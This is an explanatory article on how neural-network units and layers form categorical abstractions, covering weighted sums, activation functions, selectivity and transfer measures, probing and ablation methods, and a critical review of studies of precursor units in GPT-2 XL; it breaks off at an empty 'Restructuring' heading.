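# How neural networks form categorical abstractions: mechanisms within units and across layers

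## Units, layers and what counts as a category

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output may be a label such as "dog" or a guess at the next word. Programmers choose the form of the arithmetic, and training on examples sets the numbers used in it. A trained network treats many different inputs alike. For example, an image classifier gives the same label to a wet spaniel and a sleeping greyhound, although the two photographs share few pixel values. Categorical abstraction is this grouping of inputs that differ on the surface but belong together.

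In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread its representation of a concept over several components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, lists this result among the early work. Researchers have since proposed some mechanisms that work inside a single component and others that need many layers.

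### Units, layers and training

The basic component is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. The input (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. The input (1, 3) gives 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the activation is 0. The weights and the bias define a flat boundary in the space of possible inputs.

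A layer is a set of units that all take the same inputs, each with its own weights. Their activations form a vector, or list of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. Image networks often apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture, and researchers usually count the resulting grid of activations as one unit.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. These steps repeat many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to, so any categories that appear there are a by-product of lowering the loss.

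### A sentence in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. To predict the next word after "The dog lost its", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (say four here, one for each word). It then looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every later layer adds its output.

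Each block has two parts. The first is a group of attention heads, which move information between positions. At the position of "its", a head computes a query vector, and at every position so far it computes a key vector and a value vector. It scores each key against the query and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the key at "dog" matches best, the vector the head adds to the stream at "its" comes mostly from the value at "dog". The last position now carries information about whose belongings "its" refers to.

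The second part is the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which treats each position separately. Its weighted-sum units take the residual stream as input, and a second set of weights turns their activations into a vector that goes back into the stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a block computes

h′ = h + Heads(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the residual stream on entry. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token it knows, and "ball" or "collar" should come out well. Because each step only adds, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers have written so far. Barez and colleagues call this view central to the study of transformers, since it lets researchers divide the computation into separate contributions.

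Pichat (2024) points out in *Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that a layer never operates on the token itself, only on a vector that encodes it. By the time that vector reaches an MLP layer, it also contains information that attention heads have added from the surrounding text. The same word can therefore produce different activations in different sentences, which matters when describing categories of words.

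### Extension and graded membership

Here, a category is a set of different inputs that a network treats alike in some respect that it uses. The members of this set are the category's extension. For a single unit, the usual way to find the extension is to choose a threshold and take every input that activates the unit above it. The threshold can greatly affect which inputs are included. If a unit's activation is about 9 for dogs, 6 for wolves and 1 for chairs, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 removes wolves from the category.

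Membership can also come in degrees. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) treats the strength of a unit's activation as the degree to which a token belongs to the unit's category. The analogy comes from the psychology of human categories, in particular Eleanor Rosch's proposal in the 1970s that people judge membership by resemblance to a prototype, the most representative example. It is a useful convention. If a unit activates at 9 for "dog" and 6 for "wolf", calling the dog a "better member" of the category assumes that later layers use the difference.

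A category in this sense does not have to match a human word or belong to a single unit. Some units respond to several apparently unrelated things, and a fixed combination of many units, called a direction, can represent a category that no single unit represents.

### Four meanings of "abstract"

Researchers who call a representation abstract may have any of four properties in mind.

**Selectivity** means that the unit responds to members and not to other things. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured it with an index:

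SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest mean activation for any class, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all the other classes. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

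**Invariance** means that the response stays the same despite differences between members of a category. In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) describe the responses to dogs of every breed, size and viewing angle as a cloud of points in the space of activations. They describe recognition as separating the dog cloud from the cat cloud. Complete invariance would shrink the cloud to a point. Since that rarely happens, many vision scientists prefer the word "tolerance", which can be partial.

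**A sharp boundary** means that the response changes abruptly at the edge of the category. If an image changes in small steps from a wolf into a dog, the activation of a dog unit stays low, jumps, and then stays high. A ReLU unit by itself has a definite edge, where its activation leaves zero, but beyond that edge the activation rises steadily with the weighted sum of its inputs instead of jumping to a stable level.

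**Transfer** means that the same internal code works in contexts it was not fitted to. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) defined an abstract format this way in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neurons in monkeys whose task switched without warning between two sets of rules. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two rule sets apart from neural activity on, for example, rewarded trials only, then tested it on unrewarded trials. If it still succeeded, the neurons carried the rule set in an abstract format. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes the same kind of test in artificial networks, where a shape classifier is trained on red objects and tested on blue ones. A related measure, the parallelism score, compares the direction that separates the shapes among red objects with the direction that separates them among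 blue ones.

Invariance and transfer are easy to confuse because both involve variation. A representation that discarded everything except the category could transfer, but it could hold only one category, as Marcus Benna noted at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019). A representation can instead keep the other information along separate directions. Bernardi and colleagues found this arrangement in the monkeys' brains and in simulated networks, with several variables in a transferable format at once.

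### Three hard cases

Suppose a lookup table stores every dog photograph in the training set and outputs 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Tested only on the training set, it would be perfectly selective for dogs, with a very sharp boundary, and it would also appear invariant because its output is the same for every dog. But it would output 0 for any new dog photograph, even a slightly brightened copy of a stored one.

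A network can contain a less obvious version of the lookup table. Bernardi and colleagues consider a code that assigns each condition its own random pattern of activity. With enough neurons, a linear classifier trained on all the conditions can read the category from this code, even on new trials of those conditions. But a classifier trained on half the conditions does no better than chance on the other half. Success on new examples of familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence of transfer to new conditions.

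A unit that fires for all green things can look like an excellent frog detector, responding steadily across poses and sizes, if frogs are the only green objects in the test images. Its selectivity for frogs falls sharply if the images also include leaves, and it fails to respond to a brown frog. As a detector of green, though, the same unit may be invariant to shape and work in all kinds of scenes. It may still lack a sharp boundary, since its activation can fall gradually as green shades into yellow. None of the four properties has a definite value until the category and the comparison set are specified.

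A unit can have the highest possible selectivity index for the class "dog" while responding to only one breed. If a unit responds with an activation of 10 to poodles and 0 to everything else, and one dog photograph in twenty shows a poodle, its mean activation is 0.5 for dogs and 0 for the other classes. Its index for "dog" is therefore 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, even though it misses 95 per cent of dogs. The unit detects poodles well, and a later layer might combine it with units for other breeds, but its score does not measure invariance across dogs.

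Brain recordings show the same separations as the thought experiments. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, a study of the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, found that more selective neurons tended to be less tolerant of changes in size and position. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a classifier's accuracy at reading an object's shape from neural activity stayed flat during learning. Its accuracy on a different set of stimuli from the one it was trained on increased, a change the ordinary measure would have missed.

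### Recording, probing and intervening

The simplest experiment is to run many inputs through a network and record a unit's activations. If the inputs are well chosen, the recordings can show the unit's selectivity, its invariance and the sharpness of its category boundary for those inputs. They cannot show that the rest of the network depends on the unit, because a correlation between its activation and a behaviour could equally come from an earlier cause of both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which ranks evidence of association below evidence from intervention.

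A linear probe tests whether a category can be decoded from the activations of a whole layer. Researchers freeze the network, collect activation vectors h with labels such as "dog" and "not dog", and train a separate classifier that computes the score w·h + b. High accuracy on new examples shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the label, but not that the network uses this information. Some of the accuracy may also come from the probe's own capacity to learn the labels, so careful researchers also train the probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

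A linear probe's success is not conclusive evidence that a network has learned a linear representation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables through a fixed nonlinear function and fed the result to small networks. A linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly from a trained network, but did so equally well from an untrained network with random weights once it had about 100 units. The networks differed when the researchers instead predicted the activations from the variables, which explained about 20 per cent of the activations' variation in the random network and 99 per cent in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. Testing the probe on values outside its training range also separated random from trained networks, though the gap narrowed when the networks were very wide.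 A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a single weighted sum cannot recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

To learn whether a network uses a category, researchers have to change something inside it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting its activation to zero. Zero is arbitrary, however, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the common alternatives, such as replacing the activation with its average or with its value on a contrasting input. Researchers can also ablate a direction found with a probe by subtracting the part of h that lies along w.

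Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrite one layer's output with the saved values, and check how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the patch tests only what differs between them.

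Patching values from a working run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the other direction tests whether the original values were necessary. These tests can give different results. If either of two components can do a job alone, restoring one repairs the behaviour, but knocking one out changes nothing because the other is still there. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that sufficiency under patching and necessity under ablation depend on different quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions. A unit that seems dispensable under ablation may therefore still carry the category.

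The conclusion can depend just as much on what the researcher measures afterwards. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit from an image classifier could badly damage accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Ablation cannot show whether a network needs selective units in the first place, because it removes a unit from a network that trained with it. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. In one image classifier, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no drop in accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of roughly two percentage points. The two findings are compatible, because a network that has developed selective units can depend on them for particular classes even if another network can learn the same classes almost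 as well without them.

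## How a single weighted sum groups inputs

A single unit can already form a category, because many different inputs produce the same weighted sum. In vector notation, the formula given earlier for its activation becomes

a = f(s), with s = w·x + b

where w·x is the sum of the inputs (the vector x) multiplied by their weights (the vector w). The inputs for which s = 0 form the flat boundary mentioned earlier: a line if the unit has two inputs, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane (the equivalent in higher dimensions) if it has more. The boundary lies at right angles to w. The size of s is the distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of w, and its sign shows which side the input is on.

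Moving an input parallel to the boundary leaves the weighted sum s unchanged. In a unit with 1,000 inputs, s therefore stays the same along 999 independent directions of variation and changes along only one. Two very different photographs activate the unit equally if their vectors differ only in those 999 directions, which is the simplest source of invariance in a network. The weights set the angle of the boundary, and the bias shifts it without tilting it.

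### "Both", "either" and "at least m of n"

Moving the boundary can change the logic of the category. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described model neurons whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Dehghani (2026) explains in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* that a unit of this kind with two inputs and a threshold of two outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and that lowering the threshold to one makes it output 1 when at least one input is 1. A negative bias acts as a threshold. If both weights are 1, w·x can be 0, 1 or 2, so a bias of −1.5 requires both inputs to be 1, while a bias of −0.5 requires at least one.

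A unit with n inputs of weight 1 and a bias of −(m − ½) responds when at least m of the inputs are active. With five inputs, a bias of −0.5 requires at least one active input, −2.5 requires at least three, and −4.5 requires all five. Changing the bias while keeping the same weights can therefore produce five nested categories.

A negative weight makes an input count against membership. Weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of −0.5 give "the first and not the second". If all the weights are negative, "at least" becomes "no more than", as *NEWRON* (2021) describes. Mixed signs can express rules such as "at least two of fur, four legs and no feathers", with weights of 1, 1 and −1. The bias here is −0.5 instead of −1.5 because an input with no fur, legs or feathers already meets the "no feathers" condition.

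A negative weight does not necessarily silence a unit, whereas in the 1943 model one active inhibitory input did so whatever the other inputs were. Suppose three inputs have weights of 1, a fourth has a weight of −1, and the bias is −1.5. With all four inputs on, s is 0.5 and the unit is still active. If the fourth weight were −2, s would be −0.5, and the fourth input would silence the unit whenever it was on.

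A unit's bias, which sets its threshold, can reflect how common near misses are as well as what the category is. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied units that compute "both" for pairs of features when each input reading contains random interference from other features. If very few features are active at once, pairs with one active feature or none vastly outnumber pairs with two. The best threshold then moves from 1.5, the midpoint between the sums for one and two active features, towards 2. This leaves more room for error on the many non-members. Li and colleagues proved that the shift reduces the number of dimensions the network needs to about a quarter of what the midpoint requires.

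Trained weights are rarely all equal, so how well an m-of-n rule describes a real unit has to be tested. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, converted each activation to true or false at a chosen cut-off, ranked a unit's inputs by the size of their weights, and searched for short, accurate rules. In the final layer of several image networks, rules using as few as 3 of 128 units often exceeded 99 per cent accuracy. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was short and accurate enough to be useful, apparently because most inner units combine many inputs in unequal amounts, which a short rule can't capture accurately.

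### The knife, the gun and the spatula

The same shift from "both" to "either" happens with graded inputs, but less cleanly. Suppose a ReLU unit has two inputs, with weights of 0.8 and 0.7. The first measures how much an object is a weapon, and the second measures how much it is a kitchen tool.

| Object | Weapon, kitchen tool | w·x | Activation, b = −1.0 | Activation, b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
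| Knife | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gun | 0.95, 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Spatula | 0, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.13 |

For the knife, the weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.28. A bias of −1.0 leaves 0.28 for the knife and negative values for the other two objects, so the category is roughly the intersection of weapons and kitchen tools. With the same weights, a bias of −0.5 admits all three objects, and the category is roughly the union. A bias of −0.7 admits the knife and the gun but not the spatula, and that category has no simple name.

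A weighted sum only approximates intersection and union, because a high value on one input can make up for a low value on the other. At a bias of −1.0, an object with inputs of (1, 0.3) has an s of 0.01 and is just included, although it is barely a kitchen tool. If the weapon input could reach 1.3, a pure weapon would be included too. The weighted sum therefore differs from the standard operations in fuzzy logic, the branch of logic that allows degrees of truth, where intersection takes the smaller of two values and union takes the larger.

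Pichat compares the weighted sum to a fuzzy union, but also says that a high result means the token strongly has all the combined properties, which describes an intersection. The example shows that the same weights can fit either description. The bias determines which one applies, but Pichat's account covers only the multiplication and addition.

The "either" unit also passes on more information than the "both" unit. If a later unit takes the "either" activations as input, with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5, it outputs 0.28 for the knife and 0 for the others, exactly as the "both" unit does. The reverse is impossible, because the "both" unit gives the gun and the spatula the same output as a cushion. A low threshold therefore makes the category broader but keeps distinctions that later layers can use.

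### Activation functions as rules of membership

The activation function determines how s translates into membership. Three common choices are

ReLU(s) = max(0, s)

GELU(s) = s × Φ(s)

tanh(s) = (eˢ − e⁻ˢ) / (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below s. With a bias of −1.0, the three objects come out as follows.

| Function | Knife (s = 0.28) | Gun (s = −0.24) | Spatula (s = −0.37) |
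|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.17 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| tanh | 0.27 | −0.24 | −0.35 |

ReLU gives the clearest rule, because everything outside the boundary contributes nothing to the next layer.

GELU, which many language models use, is a smoothed version of ReLU with no sharp cutoff between members and non-members. Its output dips to about −0.17 when s is near −0.75, then rises back towards zero as s falls further. An input just outside the category, with an s of −0.24, and one far outside it, with an s of −1.52, both produce about −0.10, so a small negative activation doesn't show how close an input is to the category. Researchers have to choose where membership begins. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* by taking the 100 tokens with the highest average activation for each unit of the language model GPT-2 XL.

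Tanh is symmetrical and levels off at 1 and −1. It sorts inputs into two opposed groups, and inputs on the negative side also affect the next layer. If the weights and bias are large, it can approximate a category with a sharp boundary and nearly equal activations for all members. With b = −0.5, multiplying the weights and bias by ten raises the activations for the knife, gun and spatula to about 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86. The same change to a ReLU unit multiplies each activation by ten, so their ratios stay the same.

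### Extreme members and typical members

Given the arithmetic of a weighted sum, the input that activates a unit most is not necessarily the best example of its category, in the sense that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is.

1. Above the boundary, the activation rises with s. (For tanh the rise becomes very small, but the order stays the same.)
2. Among any set of inputs, s is largest for the one that lies farthest in the direction of w.
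3. A typical member, in the sense of a prototype, lies near the centre of the category.
4. The average of several members has an s equal to the average of their individual values, because s is a weighted sum plus a constant.
5. The average member therefore never has the highest s, unless all the members tie.

In the knife example, an object with inputs of (1, 1) has an activation of 0.5 at a bias of −1.0, well above the knife's 0.28. An impossible object with inputs of (2, 2) would reach 2.0. The activation increases the further an object exceeds the requirement.

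A unit that measured distance to a prototype would behave differently. One such design computes

a = exp(−|x − p|² / 2σ²)

where p is the prototype and σ sets the width of the category. With p at the knife and σ = 0.3, the knife scores 1, the object at (1, 1) about 0.76, the gun 0.03 and the object at (2, 2) practically 0. Activation falls in every direction from the prototype, and the members form a ball instead of filling one side of a boundary.

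The two designs can coincide, which is the best reason not to press the argument too far. Expanding the squared distance gives

|x − p|² = |x|² + |p|² − 2p·x

The squared distance between an input x and a prototype p is |x|² + |p|² − 2p·x. If all inputs have the same length |x|, the first two terms are constant, so a weighted sum with w = p ranks inputs by their closeness to p. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each MLP layer, which makes its vectors nearly equal in length. But training adjusts w to lower the loss, and the most useful direction may not point at the centre of the category. If a network mainly confuses dogs with wolves, for example, a dog unit may do best with weights that emphasise whatever wolves lack, and it would then respond most strongly to the least wolf-like dogs.

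Experiments confirm that the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can be unrepresentative of what it responds to. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) studied ResNet-50, an image classifier. One unit in its last block of layers activated most strongly for snow and skiing, and at lower levels for dogs and similar animals. The unit may respond to two separate things, so this example does not isolate the effect of extremeness, but it does show that looking only at the top images would miss the animals.

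Oikarinen and Weng also set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2 per cent of images with the highest activations accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of a unit's total effect. The top 10 per cent accounted for 31 per cent, and the top half for 77 per cent. A strongly activating image has a larger effect than an average one, but most of the total effect comes from images with ordinary activations.

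### What one boundary cannot separate

Some categories are out of reach for any single weighted sum. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limit famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. To compute exclusive-or, a unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

- (0, 0) is out: b ≤ 0
- (1, 0) is in: w₁ + b > 0
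- (0, 1) is in: w₂ + b > 0
- (1, 1) is out: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, which contradicts the last condition. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives essentially this proof.

A single unit can admit the gun and the spatula while excluding the knife. Weights of −1 and −1 with a bias of 1.2 give activations of 0.25 for the gun, 0.3 for the spatula and −0.5 for the knife. But this unit also admits a cushion at (0, 0), with an activation of 1.2. No flat boundary can exclude both the cushion and the knife while admitting the gun and the spatula, which lie on opposite sides of the line between them.

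Two units and a second layer solve the problem, and the two versions of the knife unit will do. Let h₁ be the activation with a bias of −0.5 and h₂ the activation with a bias of −1.0. A second-layer unit computes

a = ReLU(h₁ − 3h₂)

For the knife, the new unit's output is ReLU(0.78 − 0.84) = 0. The output is still 0.26 for the gun and 0.13 for the spatula, because h₂ is zero for both, and it is 0 for the cushion. The new unit responds to things that are weapons or kitchen tools but not both. The ReLU functions in the first layer are essential because without them, h₁ − 3h₂ would be a weighted sum of two weighted sums, which is another weighted sum with a single flat boundary.

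Minsky and Papert's results went well beyond exclusive-or. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) mentions their limits on parity (whether an odd number of inputs is on) and connectivity (whether the parts of a figure join up). Parity extends the same construction. With on/off units for "at least one", "at least two" and so on, the total

(at least 1) − (at least 2) + (at least 3) − …

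is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one, so ten first-layer units are enough for ten inputs. A more general method uses one unit for each combination of inputs that should count as a member and joins them with "either". Dehghani points out that this can produce any on/off category, but that the number of units can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For parity over ten inputs, it takes 512. The existence of a suitable network also does not mean that training will find it, and a practical method for training the units in between became widely known only with the work of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986.

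### Logical formulas for trained units

If units can compute "and", "or" and "not", logical formulas might describe what trained units respond to. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tested this idea on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. They used photographs in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as "water" or "blue". For each unit, they marked the locations with the top 0.5 per cent of activations, then searched for the logical combination of concepts whose area best matched the marked area. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

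The mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit that looked like a bullring detector responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 grouped concepts with related names, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 grouped things that look alike but have unrelated names, such as a detector of vertical rails described by the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape". The other 10 detected "A and not B", such as water that is not blue.

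Mu and Andreas used these formulas to predict some of the classifier's mistakes. The unit for non-blue water contributed to the label "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water in a picture blue, the label changed to "grotto". This is better evidence for the formulas than overlap alone, although it tests the whole classifier and not just the unit. Each formula summarises everything the network computes up to the unit, so a unit described by "A or B" need not have one input for A and another for B.

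An IoU of 0.099 is low partly because of the method. A concept that covers 5 per cent of all pixels cannot score above 0.1 against a mask that covers 0.5 per cent. Searching more thoroughly for formulas raises the score only slightly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length. When concepts overlapped, roughly 10 to 40 per cent of the earlier method's formulas were not the best, but where the two methods' formulas differed in one scene classifier, the mean IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077. Changing the source of labels also makes little difference. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced human labels with those of a segmentation model, which can mark any concept a user names, and the IoU for the highest activations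 rose from 0.070 to 0.079.

The restriction to top activations is a more serious problem. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into five ranges and found a formula for each. Across all five ranges, they judged that about 85 per cent of units responded to unrelated concepts, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31 per cent, though both figures rest on subjective judgement. The lowest range had the highest IoU, 0.27, but a good fit can mean very little, because 93 per cent of that range's formulas were like those the search returned for untrained networks, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues also warn that longer formulas automatically raise IoU, and most formulas from the original method were chains of "or", which can fit almost any set of examples.

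To preserve a unit's graded activations, Oikarinen and Weng propose describing it by a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single concept. Their descriptions predicted the activations of ResNet-50's units with an average correlation of 0.38, against 0.12 for single-concept labels. But the descriptions still miss most of what the units contribute. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations with the predicted ones, the score was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no better than using the unit's average activation and 1 is a perfect substitute.

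### Predictions for activations

If two input vectors activate a ReLU unit, so does every point on the straight line between them, because the weighted sum s at each point lies between its values at the ends. Raising the threshold can remove inputs from the group that activates the unit, but it never changes how the remaining inputs rank by activation. Both predictions follow from the arithmetic and hold exactly for the unit's direct inputs, but they need not hold for pixels or words that earlier layers have transformed.

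Claims about named categories can be tested. If a unit computes a weighted sum of recognisable properties, exaggerating those properties should raise its activation above the level for a typical member of the category. The same change should lower the activation of a prototype unit, which responds most to typical members. Measurements of the properties should also predict a weighted-sum unit's activation better than people's typicality ratings do.

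Removing one input can show whether a unit requires both inputs or either one. The knife's weighted sum is 0.56 without its weapon input and 0.72 without its kitchen-tool input. At a bias of −1.0, removing either input silences the unit. At a bias of −0.5, the knife remains a member in both cases, with activations of 0.06 and 0.22.

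## How a unit's category depends on the units that feed it

The knife unit had two inputs with ready-made meanings. In a trained network, many inputs come from earlier units, each with its own category. In *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (submitted December 2024), Pichat and colleagues try to explain how a unit's category arises from the categories of these earlier units, or precursor units. They divide the weighted sum into inputs, weights and addition, and propose that each part has its own effect on which tokens belong to the category.

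### Three effects in one sum

For a given token, each precursor adds Wa to its target unit's weighted sum s, where a is the precursor's activation and W is the weight of the connection.

Under the priming effect, a token that strongly activates the precursors should tend to activate the target as well, so ranking tokens by their activation in the precursors should roughly predict their ranking in the target. The name comes from psychology, where seeing one word makes a related word easier to recognise.

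According to the weight effect, a precursor with a larger connection weight should contribute more tokens to the target's category. Pichat and colleagues call this "categorical attention", although it is unrelated to attention heads. They add that different precursors tend to contribute different parts of the category. In one of their examples, one precursor supplies "manager" and another supplies the names of three football managers, "Wenger", "Klopp" and "Mourinho".

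In the co-activation effect, called "categorical phasing", a token that activates several precursors should activate the target more than a token that activates only one, because the precursors' contributions add up. For example, a precursor for weapons and a precursor for kitchen utensils would both respond to "knife", "cleaver" and "mortar".

The weight effect therefore gathers tokens from many precursors, like a union, while the co-activation effect favours tokens that the precursors share, like an intersection.

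### The test in GPT-2 XL

Pichat and colleagues tested the proposal on GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. Their data came from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write descriptions of GPT-2 XL's units. The model has 307,200 units, according to OpenAI's announcement of that work. Pichat and colleagues used the first two MLP layers, which have 6,400 units each, together about 4 per cent of the total.

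Each unit's category consists of its core tokens, the 100 tokens with the highest average activation. The precursors of each second-layer unit, the target, are the ten first-layer units with the largest positive connection weights to it. This gives 64,000 pairs of precursor and target.

The test largely cannot distinguish "both" from "either" because every category has exactly 100 members, and the bias has little influence on which 100 tokens rank first.

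The main results are rank correlations, which compare the order of two lists. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Effect | Quantities compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | A core token's rank in the target, and its total activation in the ten precursors | 0.94 |
| Weight | A core token's rank in the target, and the total weight of the precursors that share it | 0.999 |
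| Weight | The rank of a precursor's weight, and the number of core tokens it shares with the target | 0.989 |
| Weight | The rank of a precursor's weight, and the range of the shared tokens' activations in the target | 0.988 |
| Co-activation | A core token's activation in the target, and the number of precursors that share it | 0.989 |

The co-activation result was also calculated separately for each of the 6,400 target units. The correlation averaged 0.976 and was positive for more than 99 per cent of units. Activation rose quickly with the first few shared precursors and then levelled off.

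Two of the results for the weight effect have simpler explanations. The 0.999 result compares a token's rank with a sum of positive weights, which grows with every additional precursor that shares the token, so it measures co-activation as much as weight. The 0.988 result is meant to show that a strong connection helps the target tell tokens apart, because their activations cover a wider range. But strongly connected precursors also share more tokens, and larger samples have wider ranges. If activations are spread evenly over an interval, two random tokens cover a third of it on average, and five cover two thirds.

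Finally, Pichat and colleagues used a single regression to predict a token's rank in the target from all three effects. On a common scale, the coefficients were 0.86 for co-activation, 0.65 for priming and 0.56 for weight. They call these results "illustrative only" because the prediction errors failed tests of normality and the three predictors are probably highly correlated. Some of that correlation comes from the method. When several precursors shared a token, they added up their weights and their activations, so all three predictors increase with the number of precursors.

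### Clipping

A target unit rarely takes over a precursor's whole category. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, found that 86 per cent of the 64,000 precursor-target pairs shared fewer than six of their 100 core tokens. They call selecting a narrower subset from a precursor's category "clipping", by analogy with cutting a figure out of its background in a photograph. For example, one first-layer unit shares with unit 10 of the second layer the tokens "reimburse", "insured", "deductible" and "obamacare", among others, which all concern health insurance.

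If clipping selects tokens by meaning, the shared tokens should resemble one another more than all the precursor's core tokens do. Resemblance here is the cosine similarity of the tokens' embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Among the 9,007 pairs with at least six shared tokens, the average similarity was 0.537 for the shared tokens and 0.399 for all the precursor's core tokens. With embeddings from another model, BERT, the gap was much smaller, at 0.907 against 0.892.

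A random subset has the same expected average similarity as the whole list, so the difference in group size alone doesn't explain the main gap. But the gap doesn't show that the connection caused the selection. Two units that both respond to legal language might share "claim", "claims" and "claimed" whether or not one feeds the other. A useful comparison would be the overlap between units with no strong connection.

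The authors also treat the small size of the overlaps as evidence of selectivity. Their significance test assumed that only 5 per cent of pairs would share fewer than six tokens, which is strange because two lists of 100 drawn at random from GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would share an average of 0.2. Unrelated units would produce small overlaps, so the 14 per cent of pairs with six or more shared tokens are better evidence that the layers are related.

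Another test used two-dimensional maps of the tokens' embeddings for 1,610 pairs. The centre of the shared tokens and the centre of the rest fell in different quarters of the map in 87 per cent of cases, compared with the 75 per cent expected for two points placed at random. The paper also reports a principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data, but presents the results with caution because the data only partly met the method's conditions.

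### Restructuring

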